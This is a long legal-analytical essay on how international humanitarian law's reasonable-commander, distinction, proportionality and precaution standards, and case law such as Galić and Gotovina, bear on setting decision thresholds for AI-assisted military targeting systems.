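# Turning the reasonable-commander standard into decision thresholds for AI

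## The legal rules and the reasonable commander

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, including what they may attack and how much harm an attack may cause to civilians. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but, as Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, it generally accepts the central targeting provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

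Lawyers judge an attack by what a "reasonable commander" would have decided, meaning a hypothetical officer, competent and honest, with the information the actual commander had at the time. Armed forces now also use software, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI), to find targets and estimate harm. Software needs more definite instructions than a general standard of reasonableness, so it is often given a probability above which it may act and below which it must check, ask or stop.

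An invented case shows what such a number would have to do. At dusk, a drone crew is watching a pickup truck parked ten metres from a farmhouse. That morning, an informant reported that an armed group was moving rockets in a truck of the same colour. The crew has seen two men lift something long and heavy onto the truck bed. Washing hangs behind the house and one window is lit, but nobody has seen who is inside. The truck may leave in twenty minutes.

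The commander has three questions to answer:

1. Is the truck a lawful target?
2. Who else would a strike harm?
3. Is that harm excessive, given what destroying the truck would achieve?

These questions are easy to confuse, but they rest on different evidence. The informant's tip is evidence only about the truck, and the lit window is evidence only about who is in the house. Whether the harm is excessive is a judgment, not a question of fact, so two officers who agree that the truck holds six rockets and the house four people can still disagree about whether to fire. The order of the questions also matters. If the commander cannot conclude that the truck is a lawful target, the strike is off and the question of excessive harm does not arise. A system that reports a single "strike confidence" of 80% combines all of these questions, and nobody can tell which one the figure refers to.

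### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The question about the truck falls under distinction, the rule that parties to a conflict may attack only military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires them to follow it "at all times". Article 50(1) defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups of fighters, and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

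Article 52(2) sets two conditions that an object must both meet. By its nature, location, purpose or use, the object must "make an effective contribution to military action", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A tank meets the first condition by its nature. A pickup truck can meet it only through how people are using it or plan to use it, which is why the crew's evidence about the loading matters so much. The second condition gets less attention. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross one day, when it is unclear whether destroying the bridge would make any real difference to the enemy's operations.

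Article 52(3) adds a presumption that, in case of doubt, objects normally put to civilian use, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action. The truck is not on that list, though the list is only illustrative. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can rule out an attack on other objects too. They also hold that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, since states have never in practice waited for certainty. The article does not specify how much doubt is too much, and lawyers disagree about it.

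This kind of doubt is common. Schmitt and Schauss give the examples of a man digging a hole beside a road, who may be planting a bomb, and a house that once held weapons and may still hold them.

The proportionality rule applies once the target is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, taken together, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The advantage must be concrete and direct, but the harm need only be incidental and expected. Indirect harm can therefore count, although Henderson and Reece (2018), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, would exclude harm that is "but a mere possibility".

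No treaty defines "excessive". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened experts for its report *The Principle of Proportionality*, and one of them recalled that a delegate had suggested the word when states wanted an alternative to "proportionate", and that the conference kept it without much discussion. Military manuals mostly give easy examples, such as bombarding a village because of a single sniper, which is disproportionate, and an air strike on an ammunition dump with a farmer ploughing the next field, which is not. The farmhouse case falls between these, as most real cases do.

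Article 57 turns both rules into things to do before and during an attack, and adds some of its own. Its general duty is "constant care" to spare civilians. Applied to the truck, its more specific duties look like this:

| Duty in article 57 | What it could mean for the truck |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Fly a second pass with a better sensor; question the informant again |
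| Choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm | Use a smaller warhead, or wait until the truck has left the house behind |
| Refrain from an attack if the expected harm would be excessive | Do not fire |
| Cancel or suspend if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm turns out excessive | Break off when children come out of the door |
| Give effective advance warning where civilians may be affected, unless circumstances do not permit | Probably impossible here, since the truck would drive away |
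| Between targets that offer a similar advantage, pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least | Strike the same group's rockets at a depot in open country, if there is one |

These duties apply even when the harm would not be excessive. Suppose one death in the house would not be excessive compared with the gain from destroying six rockets. If the commander could have waited five minutes and struck the truck on an empty road for the same gain, the strike beside the house is still unlawful, because the commander did not take a feasible precaution. Software that checks only whether harm is excessive would allow that strike.

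### Judging from what was known

The words "expected" and "anticipated" describe a forecast, so an attacker's decision has to be judged on the information the attacker had at the time. The ICRC report treats this as inherent in the wording. It warns that anyone reviewing a strike afterwards must keep hindsight out of the analysis, especially when the actual damage is obvious and differs greatly from what the attacker expected.

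The farmhouse case could end in two ways. In the first, the commander uses the twenty minutes. The crew watches the house, a second source reports that the family left a week ago, and the lamp turns out to run on a timer. The commander picks a small missile and fires. A boy who had slipped back unseen dies inside, but his death does not prove a breach. In the second, the commander fires at once, without checking the truck or the house again. The truck does hold rockets, the house is empty, and no civilian is hurt. The commander has still breached article 57 by skipping checks there was time to make.

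In the ICRC's view, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to obtain the information needed for a meaningful assessment of civilian harm. "What was known" therefore includes what the commander could feasibly have found out, so choosing not to know is no defence. Article 57(2)(b) also requires an attacker to break off when circumstances change. An estimate from the first minute may be useless in the eighteenth, so a system needs to keep updating its probability during the attack.

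An auditor cannot tell from a casualty count alone whether a decision was lawful. The auditor needs a record of which sources the commander had, what they indicated, what checks were possible, and how much time was available. The ICRC report mentions a proposal that parties keep such records and release them after some years, which would also make it easier to see what standards they had actually applied.

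### The reasonable commander

The phrase "reasonable military commander" does not appear in article 57, as Henderson and Reece note at the outset. They add that the phrase does not describe who bears the duty. The duty falls on those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack, whatever their rank, and the reasonable commander is the standard for judging their decisions. *The Reasonable Person on the Battlefield* (2024), a chapter in a book on the law's "reasonable person", traces the use of this standard in war to Nuremberg. The ICRC's experts likewise placed its origin in international criminal law, which tries individuals, rather than in IHL, which primarily binds the parties to a conflict.

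Henderson and Reece call the test "objective but qualified". It is objective because the commander's sincere belief is not decisive. An officer who honestly thinks that destroying one rocket justifies killing any number of farmers still fails the test. It is qualified because the hypothetical reasonable commander has the same reports, the same twenty minutes and the same enemy as the real one. Rank can matter too, since a general usually has more information than a platoon leader and can fairly be held to a higher standard. Soldiers in an ambush remain bound by proportionality, but they can feasibly check very little.

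The ICRC's experts disagreed about whether the test is subjective. One considered it inherently so, however rational and honest the commander. Another replied that the law cannot possibly prescribe a subjective evaluation, and that armed forces do not train commanders to make one. To reconcile these views, some experts proposed that an individual's guilt depends partly on that person's state of mind, while the obligation of the state or armed group is more objective. On that view, a party that puts an untrained officer in charge of strikes can violate the law even if the officer is guilty of no crime. This seems the better reading for anyone designing a system, because it separates the question of whether the attack was lawful from that of whom to punish.

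Real commanders also differ, which is a harder problem. The report cites empirical research in which people with military expertise reacted very differently to similar scenarios. It also cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for a war crimes prosecutor, which expected many commanders to agree when harm was clearly disproportionate. These can both be true if commanders agree about extreme cases and disagree about those in between. But then an engineer who tries to copy "the" reasonable commander will find no single answer for the middle cases. Courts have applied the test in only a few cases, so they have not filled this gap.

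### Rules, standards and thresholds

Legal theory describes the engineer's problem through the distinction between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what the law requires, as a speed limit of 60 km/h does. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves that to judgement in each case. *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future* (Townley, 2017) applies the distinction to the law of attacks. In the Protocol, the ban on making civilians the object of attack is a rule, while "excessive" and "feasible" are standards. The presumption of civilian status has the form of a rule but contains a standard, since its application depends on what counts as doubt.

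A decision threshold is a rule in this sense. It applies to a probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the available information supports a claim. If the software gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the truck carries rockets, then about 80 in 100 trucks with similar evidence should turn out to carry them. The threshold is the probability at which the permitted action changes. If the probability *p* is at least the threshold *t*, the system may go ahead, and otherwise it must hold. A system can have more than one threshold. For example, it might drop a truck from consideration below 0.3, send it for further checks between 0.3 and 0.9, and put it forward for attack only above 0.9.

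Any threshold permits two kinds of error. The system can treat a civilian object as a target (a false positive) or spare a lawful target (a false negative). Suppose it assesses 100 trucks carrying weapons and 100 carrying vegetables.

| Threshold | Weapons trucks attacked | Weapons trucks spared | Vegetable trucks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 spares eleven vegetable trucks but lets thirty more weapons trucks through. Some of those weapons may be used to kill people, including civilians. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the system needs better information, which the duty to verify also requires.

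Thresholds apply differently to the three questions about the farmhouse. "Is the truck a military objective?" has a yes-or-no answer, so it can be given a probability directly. "Who else would be harmed?" needs a probability that anyone is inside, or an expected number of people. "Is that harm excessive?" has no unknown fact to assign a probability to. The nearest thing to a threshold in practice is a limit on who may decide. Some states send the decision up the chain of command when the expected harm exceeds a set amount.

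### Where the threshold sits in different systems

A decision-support system analyses data and makes recommendations, but a person decides. Its threshold determines which trucks appear on that person's list and which are marked in red. Such a system can work on any of the three questions. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI mentions tools that gather online information about where civilians are, and tools that recommend the weapon least likely to harm them. In principle, the commander then applies their own threshold to the system's recommendations. The ICRC worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially under time pressure. If the commander approves every truck marked in red, the display setting becomes the threshold for attack, even if its designer did not intend that.

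Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its threshold is how closely its sensor readings must match a stored "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use AI, and the threshold need not be a probability. Mines meet the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and a mine's threshold can be as simple as a weight.

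Since no person decides after activation, the ICRC argues that the commander must assess beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Lawyers disagree about when such an "attack" begins, but on the ICRC's reading it begins at activation. A profile match can at best help identify the truck as a target, and it does that poorly when the truck is a target only because of its use. It provides no information about the house, so the commander has to deal with incidental harm by other means, chiefly by limiting where, for how long and against what the weapon operates. Armed forces mostly do this already, typically using these weapons against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians.

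The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* notes that the same software for automatic target recognition could control a weapon directly or feed a recommendation to a person. A threshold score of 0.8, for example, may be adequate for drawing a box on a screen but reckless for releasing a missile.

A general software agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. IHL does not apply to it outside armed conflict, but the problem has a similar structure. An agent told to clear out old customer records may be fairly sure that a folder is obsolete but have no idea who else relies on it. The threshold is applied before each action that is hard to undo, and in this case determines whether the agent deletes the folder or asks the folder's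 owner first.

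## What courts have required of a reasonable commander

Most judges who have ruled on whether an attack was reasonable did so in criminal trials. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal may mean only that the evidence was insufficient. An engineer can still draw parts of a specification from the decisions: whose information and judgement count, how much checking is required and, in one case, a numerical standard.

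### Whose facts and whose judgement

In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg decided the Hostages case. One of the charges was that General Lothar Rendulic had laid waste to Finnmark, in northern Norway, during the German retreat of 1944. Rendulic feared that Soviet forces would pursue his army and use whatever he left standing, so he had his troops destroy houses, bridges and ports. The pursuit he feared did not come. The tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction could well be called unnecessary, but it acquitted him on this charge because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. (It convicted him on others.)

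The ruling protects a commander who reaches a mistaken conclusion, if they first considered the relevant factors and the available options. When the commander relies on a system, "as it appeared" refers fairly literally to the reports, images and probabilities on the screen at the moment of decision. If the software overwrites an estimate of 0.6 with one of 0.9 when a new image arrives, nobody can reconstruct what the commander saw before the update.

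Rendulic's case concerned the destruction of property and did not involve weighing civilian deaths against military gain. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor did address that weighing. In paragraph 50 of its 2000 report, it observed that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably not give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It chose the commander's judgement as the standard, while accepting that commanders from different military traditions would disagree in close cases. The report is advice to a prosecutor and not a court judgment, but lawyers cite it often. It supports using competent officers, preferably from more than one country, as the reference group when collecting human judgements to set or test a system.

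Two other passages are relevant to automated systems. In paragraph 29, the committee suggests that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily show that they are generally inadequate. Engineers think about error rates in a similar way, although the committee gave no percentage. A good average also cannot make a particular reckless strike lawful. The committee also considered the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which officials at another agency had wrongly identified as a Yugoslav military procurement office. It would not blame the aircrew for being given the wrong target, and it thought criminal charges against senior leaders were inappropriate because they too had received wrong information. A commander can therefore act reasonably while relying on a database that is wrong, which makes checking the database more important.

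### Reasonable use of the available information

The most useful formulation for a designer comes from *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) tried the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. The trial chamber asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties (paragraph 58).

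A commander can fail this test by not gathering enough information to be reasonably well informed, or by having the information and not using it. Software is prone to the second failure. Suppose the drone's video in the farmhouse case shows the lit window, but the software analyses only the part of the image that contains the truck. The information was available, and a reasonable person would have used it.

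The chamber applied its test to two shells that hit a football match in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Although soldiers were among the spectators, the chamber considered that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive. It did not need to put a value on the soldiers or the children to decide this, and the case does not establish whether an attack on a crowd of twenty would also be excessive.

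*Galić* also deals with doubt about whether a person is a civilian. The chamber listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the relevant signs. It held in paragraph 50 that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. Under paragraph 55, a prosecutor must prove that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

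Under these two paragraphs, doubt before an attack protects the potential target, while doubt at trial protects the accused. Suppose the evidence about a man with a shovel is so balanced that one reasonable officer would believe he was a combatant and another would not. A court could hardly convict whoever shot him, but that does not make the evidence a good basis for a threshold. A designer who based the threshold on acquittals would require only enough evidence to avoid conviction, which is less than the law requires of the attacker.

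The chamber did not say how strong a "reasonable" belief must be. *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (Corn, 2012) proposes filling that gap by borrowing from US law on police searches, which requires officers to have more information for more intrusive searches.

### Checking before and reviewing afterwards

Israel's Supreme Court went further into procedure in its Targeted Killings judgment of December 2006, on the policy of killing suspected militants whom the court classed as civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. The court set conditions for each strike, mainly in paragraph 40, rather than approving or banning the policy as a whole. The army needs well-founded and thoroughly verified information about who the person is and what they have been doing, and it bears a heavy burden of proof. It must use a less harmful means, such as arrest,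 if it can. After the strike, an independent body must investigate what happened and how accurately the target was identified.

A force that uses probability estimates needs the later investigation to learn how many of the people it rated 90% likely to be militants really were. The court did not give a figure for "well-founded" either. On review, it would ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the decision, so more than one decision could be lawful.

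The air strike near Kunduz, in Afghanistan, shows how this kind of test works in a difficult case. On 4 September 2009 the German colonel Georg Klein ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked and that had become stuck on a sandbank. Infrared video showed many people around the tankers but not who they were. An informant, reached by telephone through an intermediary, repeatedly assured the Germans that they were all insurgents. The aircrew suggested a low pass to scatter the crowd, but Klein declined. The bombs killed many civilians who had come to collect fuel. The death toll is still disputed, with some estimates above 100.

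Germany's federal prosecutor closed the criminal investigation in 2010 after concluding that Klein was convinced no civilians were there. Relatives of the dead sued for compensation and lost at every level. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2016 that German state liability law did not cover military operations abroad, and added that Klein had in any case not culpably breached his duties, given what he could find out at the time. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), brought by a man who had lost two sons, the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated the deaths adequately. The court did not rule on whether the strike complied with IHL, so people who cite *Hanan* as clearing the strike are mistaken.

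The German reasoning is weakest, I would argue on its own terms, in how much it let one informant carry.

 

Asking the same person seven times still yields only one source, so software that counts each repeated report as new evidence will assign far too much confidence to what that person says. Such details are rarely public. *Know Your Enemy* (Marchant, 2019), a comparison of American, British and German targeting mistakes, attributes the unusual number of German court cases partly to political pressure on Germany to appear transparent about its operations abroad.

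The same European court reached a different result in July 2025, in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. Part of that case concerned Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing all 298 people on board. The court thought the missile crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it still held Russia responsible because Russia had not taken proper steps to verify the target. The case was about a state's liability, and a sincere mistake is a much weaker defense to that than to a charge of individual guilt.

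### "Excessive" and "clearly excessive"

Two chambers of the ICTY disagreed about the Old Bridge of Mostar, which a Croat tank destroyed in November 1993. In *Prlić* (2013), the trial chamber found that the bridge was a military objective because the Bosnian army used it to move troops and supplies. But its loss cut off Muslim civilians on one bank from food and medicine and had a severe psychological effect. A majority of the chamber held that this harm was disproportionate to the military advantage.

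The appeals chamber reversed that finding in 2017, with Judge Fausto Pocar dissenting. It reasoned that the bridge was a military target whose destruction offered a definite advantage, so the destruction could not count as "wanton" and unjustified by military necessity. This reasoning resolves whether the bridge was a lawful target but barely addresses whether the harm was excessive. The two judgments are therefore equally weak precedents, the trial judgment for counting isolation and lost supplies as harm and the appeal judgment for leaving them out.

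The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires more for a crime than Additional Protocol I requires for a breach. The Protocol prohibits an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack intentionally, knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. The added words all favour the accused, who must have foreseen the harm, not just been able to foresee it. The excess must also be clear, and the advantage may come from an operation wider than the attack itself. The provision applies only in international armed conflicts.

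An attack can thus be excessive, and unlawful, without being clearly excessive. If a developer programs a system to reject only clearly excessive harm, it will allow some unlawful attacks. The Statute gives no ratio for "excessive" or "clearly excessive". ICC judges applied the "clearly excessive" standard in June 2024, when they issued arrest warrants for two senior Russian officials, Sergei Shoigu and Valery Gerasimov, over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. They found reasonable grounds to believe that, even where an installation might have been a military objective, the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive. The standard of proof for a warrant is much lower than for a conviction.

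### The 200-metre standard

In August 1995 the Croatian army launched Operation Storm to retake the Krajina region from Serb forces. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the operation, and his artillery shelled four towns: Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac. The prosecution argued that he had treated whole towns as targets in order to drive out the Serb population. The defence argued that the gunners had aimed at military objectives inside the towns.

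The ICTY (2011) tried to infer the gunners' targets from where the shells fell. The trial chamber presumed that a shell landing within 200 metres of an identified military target had been aimed at it, and treated shells that landed further away as evidence of an unlawful attack. Largely on that basis, it found the shelling of all four towns unlawful. It sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18.

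Three witnesses had given evidence about accuracy:

- Harry Konings, a Dutch officer and artillery expert, discussed a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres. Factors internal to the gun and shell could shift the impact by up to 55 metres in range. External factors, such as muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density, could each shift it by 18 to 60 metres.
- Marko Rajčić, Gotovina's own artillery chief, said that a 130-millimetre gun firing from 26 kilometres had an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance and 15 metres along the axis.
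- Andrew Leslie, a UN officer in Knin with long artillery experience, considered it "acceptable" for a first shot to land within 400 metres.

None of them mentioned 200 metres. The chamber wrote in paragraph 1898 that the margin was hard to determine and that it lacked detailed evidence on several factors. It then called 200 metres a reasonable interpretation of the evidence, without showing how it had reached that figure.

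As a rough calculation, suppose a shell is subject to Konings's internal error of 55 metres and four external errors, each at his upper figure of 60 metres. If all five push the shell the same way, it misses by 295 metres. If they are independent and combine as random errors usually do, the typical total is √(55² + 4 × 60²), or about 132 metres. The same testimony can support either number, depending on an assumption the chamber never stated. Both numbers also describe a different gun at little more than half the range.

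The choice mattered a great deal in Knin. At least 900 shells hit the town in two days, and the chamber could establish exactly where only some of them fell. These are the ones it placed well away from any identified target:

| Place in Knin | Distance from nearest identified target | Shells |
|---|---|---|
| European monitors' building | about 300 m | about 40 |
| A damaged house | about 300 m | at least 1 |
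| Area on the eastern edge | about 350 m | at least 1 |
| Around the hospital | about 450 m | at least 4 |
| Near the cemetery | about 700 m | at least 1 |
| Field in front of the UN compound | between 300 and 700 m | at least 3 |

If the limit had been Leslie's 400 metres instead of 200, at least 42 of these roughly 50 shells would have counted as lawful. Gotovina's lawyers told the appeal judges that only 13 impacts in all four towns would have remained outside the 400-metre limit, and the prosecution did not rebut this.

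The inference has a further problem, because a distant impact is good evidence of unlawful aim only if properly aimed shells seldom land that far off. If one in eighteen of the 900 shells had accidentally missed its target by more than 200 metres, there would have been about 50 such impacts. The true number of distant impacts was probably higher than 50, since the chamber could not locate every shell, but it had no miss rate to compare with any count.

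### Why the figure fell, and what fell with it

In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), all five appeal judges agreed that the trial chamber had erred in deriving its 200-metre standard, for reasons set out in paragraphs 58 to 61. No evidence pointed to that figure. Konings's figures were for a range 3.5 to 12.5 kilometres shorter than the ranges the chamber had established. The chamber had discounted Leslie partly because he did not address the factors Konings had listed, yet Rajčić did not seem to have addressed them either. Only Leslie had given a figure for the rocket launchers, which were less accurate than the guns. The chamber had also used the same margin for all four towns, although the firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres. For Obrovac, it had made no finding on the type of weapon or the distance.

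The prosecution defended the 200 metres as a generous maximum that favoured Gotovina. The appeal judges replied that the trial chamber had not justified the figure that way, and a rationale supplied afterwards could not replace the missing one.

The judges split three to two on what followed. The majority held that, without an established margin of error, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target, including, in Knin, moving military vehicles. The trial chamber had read most of the other evidence, including Gotovina's order to put the towns "under artillery fire", in light of the impact analysis, so the majority found that this evidence could not support the convictions on its own. It acquitted both men.

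Judge Carmel Agius, dissenting, accused the majority of raising the margin of error "ad infinitum". The majority had rejected the 200-metre standard, but the testimony about accuracy remained, and its widest figure was 400 metres for a first shot. Agius listed impacts farther than that from a target: about 450 metres away at a factory in Obrovac, 700 at factories in Benkovac and 800 near a house in Gračac. Pocar, also dissenting, objected that the majority had rejected one standard without stating another, whether 400 metres, 100 or zero. Pocar thought the court should have asked the ordinary IHL questions of whether the attackers aimed at military objectives, respected proportionality and took precautions.

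The majority was right about the number, but Agius's argument about the distant shells is stronger. Some margins of error are implausible even when the exact margin is unknown. Moving vehicles cannot explain the impacts in Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac either, because the majority accepted that there was no evidence of such targets there. In the majority's favour, Leslie had called a 400-metre miss acceptable without saying it was the largest possible, and the case had to be proved to the criminal standard.

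A wider margin of error would not necessarily have made the shelling lawful. The trial chamber noted that if the weapons missed by up to 700 metres, this would raise the question of whether an army may use them against specific targets inside a town at all. The appeal judges expressly left that question open. Similarly, a developer who attributes a classifier's wrong identification to its high error rate raises the question of whether it should have been used for that purpose.

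The appeal also shows what a court expects of a proportionality finding. The trial chamber had held that shelling places where the Serb leader Milan Martić might be was disproportionate. The majority gave that finding little weight, partly because the chamber had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made any findings on casualties.

Anyone setting a threshold should therefore record how they derived it before relying on it. Suppose a team uses daylight images taken from 3,000 metres to set a threshold of 0.9 for identifying weapons trucks. The file should give the test data, the error rates at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the reason for choosing 0.9. It should also say what happens at dusk or from 6,000 metres, where the tests do not apply. The team should assess the other evidence about the truck separately, so that an error in the threshold does not invalidate all of it.

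### What the cases demand and what they leave open

Taken together, the decisions require a system and its users to:

- keep a timed record of what they knew, what they could have checked and what they did check;
- use all the relevant information they hold, including signs that the target is civilian;
- verify further when in doubt, and investigate independently after the attack;
- give reasons for any number, tied to evidence from the conditions in which they use it.

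They leave these quantities open:

- the probability at which a belief that a target is military becomes reasonable;
- the amount of checking that is enough when time is short;
- the rate of mistakes that a generally sound system may make;
- the amount of harm that is excessive for a given advantage, and how much more makes it clearly so.

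## Setting how sure a system must be about its target

Under Additional Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian "in case of doubt", but the courts have not settled how much doubt that takes. If the slightest doubt were enough, attackers would need 100% certainty and no army could fight, but if only overwhelming doubt counted, the rule would protect almost nobody. Governments and scholars put the threshold somewhere in between, but they disagree about whether it should move, and in which direction, when the target is valuable or the attacker's own troops are in danger.

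### The meaning of "in case of doubt"

The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 considered more definite wordings. As Schmitt and Schauss recount, Australia proposed presuming that a person whose status was in doubt was a civilian until that status was "otherwise established". Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted the presumption to last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both proposals. The second would have given programmers something for a system to detect, but it would also have protected a fighter asleep in civilian clothes.

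The conference changed one word of the draft, so that a person whose status is in doubt is "considered" rather than "presumed" to be a civilian. The delegates wanted to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who attended the conference and wrote a commentary on the Protocol, treat the two words as equivalent. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts disagree in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts on the West Point law blog Articles of War. They think a presumption, with its burdens and standards of proof, belongs in a tribunal, and that the drafters wanted a rule soldiers could apply quickly. On their reading, the rule applies only when the signs of a person's status are mixed.

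Whichever reading is right, a legal presumption is a rule for what to do when information runs out, not an estimate of how many people are civilians. Developers should therefore protect civilians through the decision threshold and keep the software's probabilities accurate. If 60% of the men at a certain camp are fighters, the software should report 60%. Starting every person at a 5% chance of being a fighter would make its probabilities wrong, and a few weak signals could still push someone over the threshold.

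### How governments and experts have filled the gap

The British military manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only when "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It adds that this rule does not override the commander's duty to protect the troops or "preserve the military situation". France made a similar reservation when it joined the Protocol. Suppose a soldier is 70% sure that a man is a fighter. The remaining 30% may well be substantial doubt if the man is walking away across a field. But if he is ten metres from the soldier's unit and reaching into his jacket, the duty to protect the troops may allow the soldier to fire with the same 70% certainty.

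In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, the ICRC tied the required certainty to what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, including the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. A crew that can watch a house for six hours can be more certain than a patrol under fire, so under this test better sensors raise the standard for whoever has them. The test is less helpful when the achievable certainty is low, because the best anyone can achieve, say 40%, may not be enough. In its earlier study of customary law, the ICRC warned against automatically attacking "anyone who might appear dubious".

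In a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, a group of experts instead defined the relevant doubt as doubt that would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. This definition is circular for a designer, who needs the threshold to know what the reasonable attacker would do. For an object normally in civilian use, they required reasonable grounds to believe that it "has become and remains a military objective". The words "and remains" matter for software that works from a stored list of targets, because an object may have stopped being a military objective since it was listed.

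The US Department of Defense's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It warned that such a presumption would demand unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Several experts called this a "clear error", according to Articles of War, and the department reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

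The revised manual requires an "honest and genuine belief", formed in good faith and on more than speculation, but sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the time available, the risk to civilians and friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. In his contribution to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, Geoffrey Corn objects that a presumption means little unless people know what it takes to rebut it. He also points out that a commander can act in good faith and still be unreasonable.

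Nasu and Watts, by contrast, worry that the American presumption could make soldiers hesitate in a firefight. Because it does not depend on doubt, it seems to require soldiers to treat everything around them as civilian until they have information to the contrary. For software, though, this is a sensible default. A system should label an object with no data attached "civilian", never "unknown, available for attack".

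### "Reasonable certainty" and "near certainty"

American forces adopted a working standard called positive identification (PID) at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, long before the manual changed. PID requires "reasonable certainty" that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. Israel used the same phrase to describe its standard in the 2014 Gaza conflict.

Schmitt and Schauss consider the label "positive identification" (PID) unfortunate. "Positive" suggests a fixed level of certainty, while the certainty the law requires varies with the situation, and commanders sometimes use PID to impose stricter requirements than the law does. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, quoted in Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*, makes a similar point about "certainty". He writes that at a headquarters with ample intelligence and time, reasonableness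 "may very well approach certainty". A soldier who has to decide quickly with few sources needs much less.

In 2013, President Obama set a higher standard for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Later presidents changed its wording, the claim it applies to, and who can grant exceptions.

| Policy | Certainty about the target | Certainty that non-combatants will be unharmed |
|---|---|---|
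| 2013 (Obama) | Near certainty that the person is the lawful target and is at the location | Near certainty |
| 2017 (Trump) | Wording withheld; reportedly reasonable certainty that the target is present | Near certainty |
| 2022 (Biden) | Near certainty that the person belongs to an approved terrorist group | Near certainty |
| Since January 2025 (Trump) | The 2017 policy again | The 2017 policy again |

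The wording for 2013 comes from guidance that the White House later released in redacted form. The other entries draw on two White House documents, *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) and President Biden's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* (October 2022). President Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum on 30 January 2025, and his first-term policy has applied since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). In February 2025, CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the change had widened the range of people commanders could target.

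These policies attach certainty to different claims. "The man in the car is Ahmed", "Ahmed is in the car now" and "Ahmed is a member of the group" can all have different probabilities. Just Security notes that the Trump administration's reported change from requiring near certainty that a particular person is present to requiring only reasonable certainty need not breach the law of war. If everyone in a camp is a lawful target, it makes no legal difference whether the leader is among them. But if the leader is the only fighter in a house, there is no lawful target when he is absent. A system should therefore store each probability with the exact claim it refers to.

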